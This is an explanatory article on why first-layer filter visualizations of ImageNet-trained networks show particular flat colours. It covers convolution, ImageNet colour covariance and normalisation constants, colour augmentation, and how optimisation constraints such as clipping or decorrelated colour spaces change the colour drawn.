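# Colour preferences in first-layer visualizations of ImageNet-trained networks

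## First-layer filters and the colours seen in their visualizations

Convolutional neural networks are computer models that analyse images, most often to sort photographs into categories. Many of the best-known ones were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard competition set holds about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. A network passes an image through a sequence of layers, and only the first works directly on the pixels. To find out what a unit responds to, researchers often generate an image that makes it respond strongly. For first-layer units, this image is often a nearly plain field of colour, and a few colours recur from unit to unit.

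The colours in these visualizations could be ones the network has learned to detect, but they could also reflect the mix of colours in the photographs, the rescaling applied to images before they enter the network, the training procedure, or the method that draws the picture. Telling these causes apart requires understanding what a filter computes and what the drawing method does with it.

### What a first-layer filter computes

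A digital colour image stores the amounts of red, green and blue light (RGB) in each pixel as three numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, (1, 0, 0) is pure red and (1, 0.5, 0) is orange. Three equal numbers give a grey, ranging from black at (0, 0, 0) to white at (1, 1, 1). The numbers form three grids, one per colour, called colour channels.

A first-layer filter is a small grid of weights over those channels. The computer lays the grid over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. Then it shifts the grid and does the same again until it has covered the image. This sliding operation is convolution. In a lecture on network architectures, Krishna and Kusupati (2023) illustrate it with an image of 32 by 32 pixels and a filter of 3 by 3 weights for each colour, 27 weights in all. Each filter produces one grid of responses, which is one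 channel of the layer's output. In symbols, the response of a filter at position (i, j) is

$$z(i,j) = b + \sum_{c \in \{R,G,B\}} \sum_{u,v} w_c(u,v)\, x_c(i+u,\, j+v)$$

where x is the image, w the weights and b a constant. Many networks then replace negative responses with zero.

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains the operation with Sobel's edge kernel, a filter that engineers designed by hand long before networks learned their own. The kernel's left column holds the weights −1, −2, −1, its middle column holds zeros, and its right column holds 1, 2, 1. The response is 4 over a patch that is black on the left and white on the right, and 0 over a patch of uniform brightness, where the weights cancel.

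Colour works the same way. Suppose an invented filter has the weight 0.2 at all nine red positions, 0 at the green ones and −0.2 at the blue ones. Its channel sums, which are the totals of its weights for each colour, are 1.8, 0 and −1.8. When b is zero, these sums determine the response to any uniform colour. Orange (1, 0.5, 0) gives 1.8, the complementary blue (0, 0.5, 1) gives −1.8, and every grey gives 0. Such a filter is called colour-opponent because one colour excites it and a roughly complementary colour inhibits it.

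A first-layer filter has one grid of weights each for red, green and blue, so researchers can display it as a small colour picture. In a lecture, Farhadi and Pratt (2026) do this for AlexNet, an early and influential ImageNet network. The first layer in their version has 64 filters, each with 11 by 11 weights per colour. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, recommend displaying first-layer weights as they are. The inputs to deeper filters are the many output channels of the previous layer, which have no natural colours, so researchers must compress them to three dimensions before displaying these filters in colour.

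Displaying first-layer filters requires a convention for negative weights, because screen colour values can't be negative. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) describes the usual method for image data with negative values, which is to shift and rescale them. If −0.2 becomes 0, zero becomes 0.5 and 0.2 becomes 1, the invented filter above appears as a uniform orange square. Mid-grey in such a picture represents weights of zero, and the orange means that red excites the filter and blue inhibits it.

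### Activation maximization

Looking at weights works for one layer only, and the search for a method that works at any depth led to activation maximization. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the name and the basic procedure. They fix the network's weights θ and look for the input x of a given overall size ρ that gives a chosen unit h its highest activation:

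$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \;\text{s.t.}\; \|x\| = \rho} \; h(\theta, x)$$

The search starts from an image of random pixels. Each step calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the activation, moves the image slightly in the direction that increases it, and rescales the image to the average norm of the images in the dataset. The search stops when the activation barely increases. Without the rescaling, a first-layer filter's activation would have no maximum, because the response is linear and doubling the pixel values doubles the filter's weighted sum.

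If the input's length is limited to ρ, the input that most activates a first-layer filter can be found exactly. The weighted sum equals the length of the weight vector times the length of the input times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is largest when the input has length ρ and points the same way as the weights, at x* = ρw/‖w‖. Erhan and colleagues describe this optimal pattern as proportional to the filter itself. For a single position in the first layer, activation maximization therefore gives the same pattern as a picture of the weights, as long as the size of the input is the only constraint.

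That work did not consider colour. It used greyscale handwritten digits and 12 by 12 pixel patches of natural images without colour. Optimisation from different random starting images mostly led to the same pattern, but with 20 by 20 pixel patches it no longer led to a single pattern. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) credits the optimisation problem to the 2009 report and writes it for an image with several colour channels, the form used today.

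What to maximize is a further choice. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, list several objectives, of which two matter here. One is the response of filter f at a single position, and the other is the response of its whole output channel:

$$\max_x \; z_f(i,j;\,x) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_x \; \sum_{i,j} z_f(i,j;\,x)$$

In the first layer, the single-position objective changes only the patch under the filter. The channel objective changes the whole image, and most pixels fall under several of the filter's weights because neighbouring placements overlap. Olah and colleagues used the channel objective for most of their images. They found that plain optimisation fills the image with fine noise, so they added several corrections. One correction uses elementary statistics to change the colour coordinates in which the optimiser takes its steps.

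### Covariance, principal components and whitening

Covariance measures how two quantities vary together. Suppose a dataset has only four pixels and two colours, with (red, green) values of (0.8, 0.8), (0.2, 0.2), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). The mean of each colour is 0.5. The variance, which is the average squared difference from the mean, is 0.05 for each colour. The covariance, which is the average product of the red and green differences, is 0.04. It is positive and nearly as large as the variances because the bright pixel is high in both colours and the dark one is low in both. For real images, the same calculation over red, green and blue gives a three-by-three table called the colour covariance.

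Principal components are the directions along which data vary independently in this sense, ordered by how much the data vary along each. In the example, the bright and dark pixels lie on a line where red and green rise together, and the variance along it is 0.09. The reddish and greenish pixels lie on a line where one colour rises as the other falls, with a variance of 0.01. So the four pixels differ mainly in lightness and only slightly in hue. Similarly, the first axis in photographs runs from light to dark, and two weaker axes run roughly from orange to blue and from green to magenta.

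Whitening removes the imbalance. *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (2014) describes it as two linear operations: a rotation that aligns the data with the principal components, and a rescaling that gives every component the same variance. In the example, the computer divides the lightness coordinate by 0.3 and the hue coordinate by 0.1, the square roots of their variances. All four pixels are then equally far from the mean, and the small difference in hue has become as large as the difference in lightness.

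Whitening does not have a unique result, since whitened data stay white under any further rotation. *Optimal whitening and decorrelation* (2015) compares five standard versions. One of them, ZCA whitening, rotates the data back to the original axes. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020) shows on small colour photographs that ZCA whitening preserves the spatial and colour structure of the images.

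The same tools apply to patches as well as single pixels. A colour patch of 3 by 3 pixels is a list of 27 numbers, and its principal components combine colour with spatial pattern. According to *Hebbian learning with gradients* (2021), the correlation in greyscale images is mostly between neighbouring pixels and a simple filter can remove it, but colour complicates matters because the channels also correlate with one another.

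### The colours that need explaining

ImageNet networks tend to have two kinds of filter in their first layer. Gabor filters are patches of parallel light and dark stripes that respond to an edge or a grating at one orientation. Colour-contrast filters respond to one colour against a near-complementary one, such as blue against yellow, and often look like soft blobs. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) describes this mix in four AlexNet-type networks trained on ImageNet from different random starting weights. InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, has the same two kinds, but its filters are messier than those of other models. This may be because the training signal reached its early layers only weakly, as the network predates techniques that make deep networks easier to train, but nobody has confirmed this.

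Optimised images look different. Badger's blog post *Feature Visualization I* applies the channel objective to InceptionV3, a later network of the same family, and shows the results for the first 16 of the 32 filters in its first layer. The images have almost no pattern. Badger describes their colours as resembling the CMYK printing palette (cyan, magenta, yellow and black), but with green in place of yellow. Some images are plain grey, which Badger attributes to a lack of gradient, meaning that no small change to the image altered the filter's response, so the procedure could not improve it.

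Badger made these images by optimising at one size, scaling the picture up and optimising again, blurring slightly at every step. Similar colours appeared without the enlargement, and a minority of those images also showed a fine grid. This suggests that the enlargement did not cause the colours, but the comparison does not test whether the objective, the starting image or the colour coordinates did.

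This is one author's observation, made by eye on half the filters of one model. Badger knew of no earlier report of a network learning a palette and did not know whether the behaviour was specific to InceptionV3. In the same post, Badger also reports solid colours and simple patterns in the early layers of GoogLeNet, and a "color filter" in the first layer of ResNet-50, which has a different design. Plain colours are therefore not unique to InceptionV3, though the particular set of four may be.

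*Every Filter Extracts A Specific Texture In Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) finds a related result with another method. It reconstructs images from single output channels of VGG-19, also an ImageNet network, and finds monotonous colours and simple structures in the low layers and richer ones higher up. For InceptionV3, the summed channel objective is a likelier reason for the plainness than the small size of the filters, which are 3 by 3 in both networks. Filters that small can carry a pattern, since Sobel's kernel is also 3 by 3 and responds only to edges.

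The dataset alone does not determine which colours dominate. The four networks studied by Li and colleagues all learned from the same images. In one, the two filters with the highest average response were for constant black and constant light blue, while in two others no such filter appeared among the top eight. Li and colleagues had expected more consistency. They ranked filters by strength of response, so a blue filter could still appear further down the list in the other two networks.

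Inspection by eye is also weak because a colourful filter is not evidence of learning until someone has compared it with an untrained one. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares learning rules on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs. The first-layer filters look like colour-opponent patches in all five conditions, one of which is an untrained network with random weights. Random weights for red, green and blue will differ by chance, and any difference shows up as colour on a screen.

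### Four things a colour preference can mean

Someone who sees an orange image and concludes that the network prefers orange may be making any of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The weakest possibility is that the colour is a *display artefact*, produced by the optimisation or the rendering rather than by the filter. If the same filter appears orange with one choice of colour coordinates and pink with another, the difference comes from the visualization method. This is a practical concern, because Olah and colleagues report that their visualizations changed considerably when they optimised in decorrelated coordinates.

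If the preference is in the weights, it may be a *statistics-driven preference*, one that would arise from the same images under any labels. The main reason to take this seriously comes from *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (Chowers and Weiss, 2022). They trained networks on correct labels and on random ones, and measured how much weight the first-layer filters, taken together, place on each principal component of the image patches. The two profiles were nearly the same. Mixing a set of filters by a rotation does not change this measure, so two networks can share a profile and still differ in the colours of their individual filters. The result supports a claim about the layer as a whole and is compatible with the differences between the four networks above.

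A *task-driven preference* depends on the labels or the training objective. *Detecting Colorized Images via Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) provides a plausible example. Its network, trained to distinguish natural photographs from artificially coloured ones, has first-layer filters that are almost all sensitive to colour and show no apparent orientation, unlike those of ordinary classifiers. Such filters suit the task, but the network was also trained on different images, so the task alone may not explain the difference.

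*Functional use* is how much later layers and the final output depend on a filter's colour signal. A network can learn a colour filter without depending on it much. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) trained AlexNet without labels, and most of the first-layer filters captured only colour, which according to the paper typically matters little for recognising objects.

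These claims are compatible. The photographs may determine an orange–blue filter's colour direction, and the labels may determine its strength. The display may also exaggerate the filter's hue, and later layers may or may not use the filter.

A colour preference can reflect dataset statistics and also be a learned feature. The weights are random before training, and the images change them only through learning. In the formula that Chowers and Weiss derive for a simplified network, the profile of the filters depends on the statistics of the patches, the learning rate and the number of training steps. A filter's origin also doesn't affect what it detects. The invented filter from earlier responds to orange with 1.8 and to blue with −1.8 however its weights were produced, and a later layer can use that difference. Labels can make a colour useful only if it occurs in the images. One can instead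 ask whether the preference would remain if the labels changed and the images stayed the same, which is a question with a definite answer.

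## ImageNet's colour distribution and the effect of normalisation

If a colour preference persists when the labels are changed, it most likely comes from the colours of the photographs, which stay the same. ImageNet's photographs are slightly warm on average, and their red, green and blue values are correlated. Training code shifts and rescales the three channels before an image enters the network, which removes the warm average but not the correlation.

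### The average colour

On a scale from 0 to 1, the usual figures for ImageNet's average pixel are 0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue, which is a slightly brownish grey. Other collections of everyday images also average highest in red and lowest in blue. A thread on the forum of the fast.ai software library, *Calculating our own image stats (imagenet_stats, cifar_stats etc.)*, lists means of 0.491, 0.482 and 0.447 for CIFAR. A thread on the PyTorch forum, *Torchvision transforms nomalize value selection*, gives 0.432, 0.395 and 0.376 for Kinetics, a collection of video clips. The user who started the fast.ai thread was working with medical images, whose means were about 178, 139 and 179 out of 255, with green lowest and blue about as high as red. The order therefore depends on what people photograph rather than on digital colour itself.

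Some of the warmth probably comes from the materials photographed. *Statistics of cone responses to natural images* (Ruderman, Cronin and Chiao, 1998) measured 12 scenes of leaves, bark, rocks and soil and found that, under simulated daylight, the average scene was much yellower than a grey surface. Many ImageNet photographs show rooms, where warm lamps may add to the effect. Automatic white balance works against it by adjusting a camera's channels so that white objects look neutral. The three channel means alone don't show how much materials, lamps and cameras each contribute to the cast.

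### Why the channels rise and fall together

In the previous section's four-pixel example, red and green mostly rose together, as they do in real photographs. *Dimensionality reduction for image and texture set compression* (2020) illustrates this by plotting the red and green values of an image's pixels against each other.

The main cause is the amount of light. A surface in shadow reflects less light at every wavelength, so all three values fall at once. Ruderman and colleagues measured the effect without the colour processing of an ordinary camera. They took 43 exposures of each scene, each through a different narrow band of the spectrum, and calibrated them against a white and a black reference square. From these they calculated how strongly each of 196,608 pixels would excite the three types of cone, the colour receptors of the human eye. The types are L, M and S, for long, medium and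 short wavelengths. They then took logarithms, subtracted each image's mean and computed the principal components, which came very close to

$$l = \frac{L+M+S}{\sqrt{3}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{L+M-2S}{\sqrt{6}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{L-M}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The first axis runs from dark to light, the second from blue to yellow, and the third from green to red. Their standard deviations are 0.353, 0.0732 and 0.00745, so the light–dark axis accounts for about 96% of the variance, the blue–yellow axis for about 4%, and the red–green axis for less than 0.1%.

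Buchsbaum and Gottschalk had reached a similar result theoretically in 1983. They used model stimuli to study how a visual system could remove the correlation between cone signals, according to Ruderman and colleagues. They found that, under certain conditions, it could do so with one channel for lightness and two opponent channels, blue–yellow and red–green.

This result is partly geometric. When all three signals correlate positively, the first principal component gives them all weights of the same sign. The other components are at right angles to it, so each must combine positive and negative weights. Opponent axes therefore follow from the positive correlation, whatever objects the scenes contain. The receptors also contribute, because the sensitivities of L and M cones overlap so much that their signals hardly differ. Even random spectra with no correlation between wavelengths give almost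 the same components as natural spectra. Opponent axes in a set of photographs are therefore weak evidence about the objects in them.

Ruderman and colleagues also repeated the analysis on patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the size of an InceptionV3 first-layer filter, and obtained 27 components. Each had a spatial pattern in only one of the three colour directions: greys, blue and yellow, or red and green. No component contained orange or purple. When they used the original cone responses without taking logarithms, the axes stayed nearly the same, but the spread along the blue–yellow axis grew roughly in proportion to lightness. Uncorrelated colour coordinates can therefore still depend on each other in ways that covariance does not measure.

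### ImageNet's colour covariance

Cone responses are not RGB values, and 12 foliage scenes are a poor stand-in for ImageNet. A closer source is a small matrix in Lucid, the code library that accompanies the article *Feature Visualization*. A PyTorch port of Lucid, also named *Feature Visualization*, contains the nine numbers of this matrix M:

| Row of M | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
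| Red | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Green | 0.27 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Blue | 0.27 | −0.09 | 0.03 |

The code multiplies uncorrelated coordinates by the matrix M to get colours when it draws an image, but M also contains information about the colours in the photographs. If the three coordinates each have a variance of 1, the resulting colours have a covariance of M times its transpose. The figures that follow were calculated from the printed entries of M, not taken from a publication.

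The variance of red is 0.26² + 0.09² + 0.02² = 0.0761. The covariance of red and green is 0.26 × 0.27 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.02 × (−0.05) = 0.0692. The whole colour covariance is

$$\Sigma = MM^{\mathsf T} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.0761 & 0.0692 & 0.0627 \\ 0.0692 & 0.0754 & 0.0714 \\ 0.0627 & 0.0714 & 0.0819 \end{pmatrix}$$

Dividing each covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlations. For red and green, the correlation is 0.0692 / √(0.0761 × 0.0754), or 0.91. Green and blue also correlate at 0.91. Red and blue, which are farthest apart in the spectrum, correlate at 0.79.

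The columns of M are the colour axes. The first (light–dark) raises all three channels almost equally, the second (orange–blue) raises red and lowers blue, and the third (green–magenta) raises red and blue and lowers green. Their squared lengths are 0.2134, 0.0162 and 0.0038, or about 91%, 7% and 2% of the total variance of 0.2334.

This reading requires the columns to be at right angles, and they nearly are. The angle between the second and third is off by about 7 degrees, which rounding to two decimals can explain. Rounding also makes the green–magenta axis's share, the smallest, uncertain. It could be anywhere from about 1.2% to 2.1%.

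The origin of the matrix is less well documented than its contents. A thread on a question-and-answer site, *How to calculate correlation of colours in a dataset*, quotes a footnote from the article that describes measuring the colour correlations in the training set and applying a Cholesky decomposition. That method produces a triangular matrix, but this one is not triangular. An answer in the thread describes a method that fits better, which is to find the principal directions of the covariance and multiply each by the square root of its variance. One participant, Alexander Chebykin, reports that the covariance recovered from the matrix matched his own calculation up to a constant factor. This informal check by one person supports the correlations and the shares of variance, which do not depend on the constant, but not the absolute size of the variances.

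Similar axes appeared in RGB pictures long before ImageNet. Ohta (1980), in *A Region-Oriented Image-Analysis System by Computer*, computed the principal components of eight colour scenes, including a building, a seaside view, a room and a face. He wanted colour measures that would help a computer divide a picture into regions. The table compares his simplified axes with Lucid's columns, which are rescaled, like his, so that their absolute weights add up to 1. The third column has its signs reversed, since the sign of an axis is arbitrary.

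| Axis | Ohta: red, green, blue | Lucid: red, green, blue | Share of variance in Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light–dark | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.34, 0.34 | 91% |
| Orange–blue | 0.50, 0, −0.50 | 0.50, 0, −0.50 | 7% |
| Green–magenta | −0.25, 0.50, −0.25 | −0.20, 0.50, −0.30 | 2% |

Individual pictures can differ from this pattern. In Ohta's picture of a car, the second axis contrasts blue with red and green together, and the third contrasts green with red, much like the axes for human cones. The hues of the two weaker axes therefore depend on the collection of pictures and could be different in another collection.

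The older measurements also help to distinguish the effects of the scene from those of the file format. JPEG compression cannot have produced the axes in Ohta's pictures, which predate the 1992 JPEG standard, and the calibrated cone measurements involved no ordinary camera processing. Both kinds of processing may still change how much variance each axis has. Most digital cameras record one colour at each position on the sensor and estimate the other two from neighbouring positions. JPEG files separate lightness from colour and usually store colour at a lower resolution. These steps weaken fine colour detail more than broad areas of colour. They probably have little effect on the covariance of single pixels, but they could affect colour patterns inside a small patch more.

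### Where the standard deviations come from

Per-channel normalisation for ImageNet subtracts the means given above and divides by standard deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. *Understanding Image Normalization in CNNs* (2024) presents these constants as an example of inherited settings that practitioners rarely question. The standard deviations calculated from the colour covariance are 0.276, 0.275 and 0.286, about a fifth to a quarter higher than those used for normalisation.

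The constants came from a random subset of ImageNet's training images, according to pmeier (2020) in *Document origin of preprocessing mean / std*, a discussion among the developers of torchvision, PyTorch's image library. Nobody kept the list of images, the sample size or the exact preparation steps. pmeier came close to the constants by resizing each image to 256 pixels, cropping the central 224, calculating each image's standard deviation and averaging the results. Over the full training set, this gave means of 0.484, 0.454 and 0.403 and deviations of 0.225, 0.220 and 0.220. Random samples of 1,000 images gave similar values. An earlier attempt, which took the square root of the images' average variance, had given clearly different deviations.

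Averaging the deviations of single images leaves out the differences between images. Suppose a dataset has one dark image with pixel values of 0.1 and 0.3 and one bright image with values of 0.5 and 0.9. Their standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.2, which average 0.15. The standard deviation of all four pixels together is 0.30, twice as large. For images of equal size, the relation is

$$\sigma_{\text{pooled}}^2 = \bar{s}^{\,2} + \operatorname{Var}(s) + \operatorname{Var}(m)$$

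where s is the standard deviation within an image, s̄ its average over the dataset, and m the mean of an image. In the example the three terms are 0.0225, 0.0025 and 0.0625, so most of the variance comes from the difference between the dark image and the bright one.

For ImageNet, the last two terms of the formula account for the gap between the covariance and the constants. They come to 0.024 for red, 0.025 for green and 0.031 for blue. This assumes that Lucid's matrix uses the 0-to-1 scale and describes similarly prepared images, which Chebykin's check does not establish. If the assumption holds, photographs differ from one another more in blue than in red or green, as expected from a mixture of blue skies and warm interiors. Ruderman and colleagues found something comparable in foliage, where the average colour varied between scenes about as much as colour varied within them.

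### What normalisation changes

For each channel c, normalisation replaces the pixel value x with

$$x'_c = \frac{x_c - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

Subtracting a constant does not affect how two channels vary together. Dividing red by 0.229 scales its standard deviation and its covariances by the same factor, so the correlations remain 0.91, 0.91 and 0.79. The largest ratio between the three divisors is 0.229 / 0.224, so normalisation changes the relative scale of the channels by only about 2%. Principal components recalculated after normalisation still account for about 91%, 7% and 2% of the variance. The network's input therefore still varies more in lightness than in hue, as the photographs did.

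Normalisation moves the zero point to the warm average colour, so a neutral grey has a small surplus of blue. Each channel's limits also become uneven around zero, because the means are not halfway between 0 and 1.

| Channel | Pixel value 0 | Pixel value 0.5 | Pixel value 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | −2.12 | 0.07 | 2.25 |
| Green | −2.04 | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Blue | −1.80 | 0.42 | 2.64 |

On raw pixels, the invented filter from the previous section, with channel sums of 1.8, 0 and −1.8, gave 0 for every grey and equal and opposite responses to orange and blue. On normalised pixels, with b still zero, it gives 1.8 × (0.07 − 0.42), or about −0.63, for mid-grey, 7.3 for orange and −8.6 for the complementary blue. The weights are the same, but blue now moves the response further from zero than orange does. In an optimised image, blue can rise further above the zero point than red can, and whether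 it does depends on the drawing procedure.

A network can cancel the shift. Writing W for a filter's channel sums, its response to a uniform colour after normalisation is

$$z = \sum_c \frac{W_c}{\sigma_c}\, x_c + \left(b - \sum_c \frac{W_c\, \mu_c}{\sigma_c}\right)$$

This is the response of another filter to the raw pixels, with slightly rescaled weights and a different constant. A suitable b would make the invented filter respond to mid-grey with 0 again. The same holds for patterned patches, since each weight can be divided by its channel's divisor. Normalisation therefore does not limit which colour preferences a first-layer filter can have, although it can affect which ones training reaches from a given starting point. The equivalence fails only at the edges of the image, where many networks add a border of zeros, because zero represents warm grey after normalisation but black in raw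 pixels.

### Whitening and colour augmentation

Full colour whitening changes the balance between lightness and hue, which per-channel normalisation does not. Kornia, a library of image operations for PyTorch, implements the ZCA version. From the principal directions U and their variances Λ, its code builds the transformation

$$T = U \Lambda^{-1/2} U^{\mathsf T}$$

The code also adds a very small number to each variance to avoid division by zero when an axis has almost no variation. With Lucid's figures, whitening multiplies differences along the light–dark axis by 2.2, along the orange–blue axis by 7.9 and along the green–magenta axis by 16. Per-channel normalisation multiplies differences along all three axes by about 4.4.

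Raising all three channels of a pixel by 0.1 changes its lightness, while raising red by 0.1 and lowering blue by 0.1 changes its hue. In raw RGB, the hue change is 0.8 times as long as the lightness change, measured as a distance in colour space. Normalisation leaves this ratio at 0.8, but whitening raises it to about 3, so a network trained on whitened colours would receive much stronger hue signals from the same photographs. Standard ImageNet training does not whiten, so a filter that strongly prefers orange over blue responds to an input direction with little variance. Training can still produce such filters, and explaining how requires looking at gradient descent.

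Colour augmentation changes the photographs at random during training, so that the network does not rely too closely on their exact colours. Krizhevsky and colleagues used a form of it for AlexNet that follows the colour axes. Each time an image came up in training, they drew three random numbers a₁, a₂ and a₃ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 and added the same shift to every pixel:

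$$\Delta = a_1\lambda_1 u_1 + a_2\lambda_2 u_2 + a_3\lambda_3 u_3$$

Here the u are the principal directions and the λ are their variances. Because the formula uses variances instead of standard deviations, it exaggerates the dominance of lightness in the photographs. On Lucid's figures, the typical shift along the light–dark axis is 13 times the shift along the orange–blue axis and 56 times the shift along the green–magenta axis, while the ratios of standard deviations in the photographs are 3.6 and 7.5.

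The shifts are also small. On a scale of 255 levels, a typical draw changes each channel by about three levels along the light–dark axis, and red and blue by about a third of a level along the orange–blue axis. Over the whole dataset, the augmentation leaves the axes unchanged and raises the light–dark variance from 0.2134 to 0.2139. It can make a network less sensitive to slight changes in lighting, but it cannot account for the colours of ImageNet filters and would not remove a preference produced by the photographs.

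Current software may implement this augmentation differently. Albumentations, an image augmentation library, describes its version as similar to AlexNet's and as preserving the image's mean. AlexNet's version adds the same shift to every pixel, which changes the mean, so the two procedures are not identical.

Other common augmentations alter colour far more. Rotating the hue by a random angle over the full colour circle would make orange and blue about equally common, and converting images to greyscale removes both colour axes. Two networks trained on ImageNet may therefore have received different colour distributions, so anyone comparing their filters needs to know the augmentation as well as the dataset.

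## How the visualization procedure chooses a colour

A filter whose weights make it respond more strongly to orange than to blue can still appear yellow or beige in an optimised image, because the colour also depends on the drawing procedure. The procedure determines how far each colour channel can move, in which coordinates it moves, and how the result is displayed. For a filter whose response is a plain weighted sum, the effect of each choice follows from the definition of convolution. The derivations and worked examples below use that definition and are not taken from any publication.

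### Why the image becomes a flat colour

The patch of fixed norm that gives the highest response at a single position is the filter itself. If instead each pixel value only has to stay between 0 and 1, the response is highest when every value under a positive weight is 1 and every value under a negative weight is 0. This patch keeps the signs of the weights but not their sizes, so a weight of 0.01 produces as strong a colour as a weight of 0.5.

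When the objective is the sum over a whole output channel, the spatial pattern disappears as well. The sum is

$$J = \sum_{i,j} z(i,j) = \text{constant} + \sum_{c}\sum_{i,j}\sum_{u,v} w_c(u,v)\,x_c(i+u,\,j+v)$$

Gradient ascent needs to know how J changes when one pixel value changes. A filter that moves one pixel at a time places each of its weights on a given pixel exactly once, so the gradient at pixel (p, q) is

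$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_c(p,q)} = \sum_{u,v} w_c(u,v) = W_c$$

This is the filter's channel sum for colour c. It does not depend on the pixel's position, so every pixel gets the same push, except near the border, where fewer placements of the filter overlap. It does not depend on the current image either, so the push is the same at every step. The ascent adds one uniform colour to the starting image, and a slight blur at each step removes the random pattern of the start.

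Sobel's edge kernel responds strongly to vertical edges, but its weights add up to zero, so the channel objective has no gradient and the image never changes. A filter whose channel visualization is a plain colour may therefore also detect edges.

### One filter drawn in three colours

Three common procedures, each starting from mid-grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), give different colours for a filter with channel sums of 0.5 for red, 0.1 for green and −0.4 for blue.

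A *fixed-length constraint* limits how far the image as a whole may move from its starting point. Moving every pixel in the direction of the channel sums makes the best use of that distance. A distance of 0.65 per pixel gives (1.0, 0.6, 0.1), which is orange.

*Clipping* lets each value change freely until it reaches 0 or 1, then holds it there. Red reaches 1 first, at which point the colour is the same orange as before. Blue reaches 0 after 1.25 times as many steps as red, and green reaches 1 after five times as many, so the final colour is (1, 1, 0), a pure yellow. The final colour depends only on the signs of the channel sums. If the green sum were −0.01 instead of 0.1, the image would end up red, although the filter would hardly have changed.

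*Ascent in a decorrelated colour space* changes the image through other coordinates. The optimiser adjusts three uncorrelated numbers s for each pixel, and the matrix M from Lucid's code turns them into a colour, x = Ms. By the chain rule, the gradient for s is MᵀW, where W holds the three channel sums. A step of that size changes the colour by

$$\Delta x \propto M M^{\mathsf T} W = \Sigma W$$

where Σ is the colour covariance. With the covariance calculated earlier from Lucid's matrix, the three components are

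$$\begin{aligned}
\text{red:}\quad & 0.0761(0.5) + 0.0692(0.1) - 0.0627(0.4) \approx 0.020\\
\text{green:}\quad & 0.0692(0.5) + 0.0754(0.1) - 0.0714(0.4) \approx 0.014\\
\text{blue:}\quad & 0.0627(0.5) + 0.0714(0.1) - 0.0819(0.4) \approx 0.006
\end{aligned}$$

Blue now rises, although the filter's blue sum is negative. Multiplying the change by 25 and adding it to mid-grey gives about (1.00, 0.84, 0.64), a pale warm tone.

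The filter's channel sums extend about six times as far along the orange–blue axis as along the light–dark axis. Multiplying by the covariance scales each part by the variance of its axis, which is 13 times as large for light–dark, so the change in lightness ends up about twice the change in hue. Lightness dominates the picture because it varies more in the photographs, even though the filter itself is mostly about hue.

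| Procedure | Colour drawn (red, green, blue) | Appearance | Filter's response, with b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | 1.00, 0.60, 0.10 | Orange | 0.52 |
| Clipping | 1, 1, 0 | Yellow | 0.60 |
| Decorrelated colour space | 1.00, 0.84, 0.64 | Pale warm tone | 0.33 |

Yellow excites the filter most under clipping because each channel can move all the way to the end of its range that raises the response. Normalisation makes these ranges uneven, but the colour is still yellow. Orange gives the largest increase in response for a given distance from grey. Either colour could reasonably be called "the colour this filter prefers", so a visualization needs a statement of its constraint.

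These three directions correspond to three ways of measuring distance that Olah and colleagues compare in *Feature Visualization*. The direction of steepest ascent depends on how the size of a step is measured. Under ordinary distance (L2), it is the gradient, here the channel sums. Under L∞, which counts only the largest change in any single value, it is the sign of each gradient component. Distance in decorrelated coordinates gives the covariance-weighted direction. Olah and colleagues found that the three directions looked radically different for a unit in GoogLeNet, although each improves the same objective.

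### Stride and ReLU bring patterns back

Many first layers move their filters more than one pixel at a time, and the step length is called the stride. InceptionV3's first layer turns an image 299 pixels wide into an output 149 positions wide, which fits a 3 by 3 filter with a stride of 2. With this stride, each pixel falls under only the four corner weights, the top and bottom middle weights, the left and right middle weights, or the centre weight, depending on its position. The gradient therefore takes four values per colour, which repeat every two pixels and add up to the channel sum.

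Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, describe the same uneven overlap. With size 3 and stride 2, some pixels receive twice as many contributions as others along one dimension, and four times as many in two dimensions. They studied it mainly in networks that generate images, but the backward calculation through any strided convolution involves the same operation. In one experiment, a second network scored the generated images and supplied the gradients for improving them. The images showed a strong pattern repeating every two pixels when that network's first layer had a stride of 2, but only a very mild one when it had an ordinary first layer.

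Clipping hides such a grid if all four gradient values for a colour have the same sign, because every pixel eventually reaches the same limit. The grid remains visible only if the signs differ. Suppose the example filter has blue weights of −0.1 at its eight outer positions and 0.4 at its centre, which still add up to −0.4. The four gradient values are then −0.4, −0.2, −0.2 and 0.4. If the red and green gradients are positive everywhere, three of every four pixels become yellow and the fourth becomes white.

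Many first layers also end with a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative responses with zero. The gradient at a pixel then includes only the weights from placements with a positive response. If every placement has a positive response, the gradient is again the channel sum and the image becomes flat. If none does, the gradient is zero and the image does not change.

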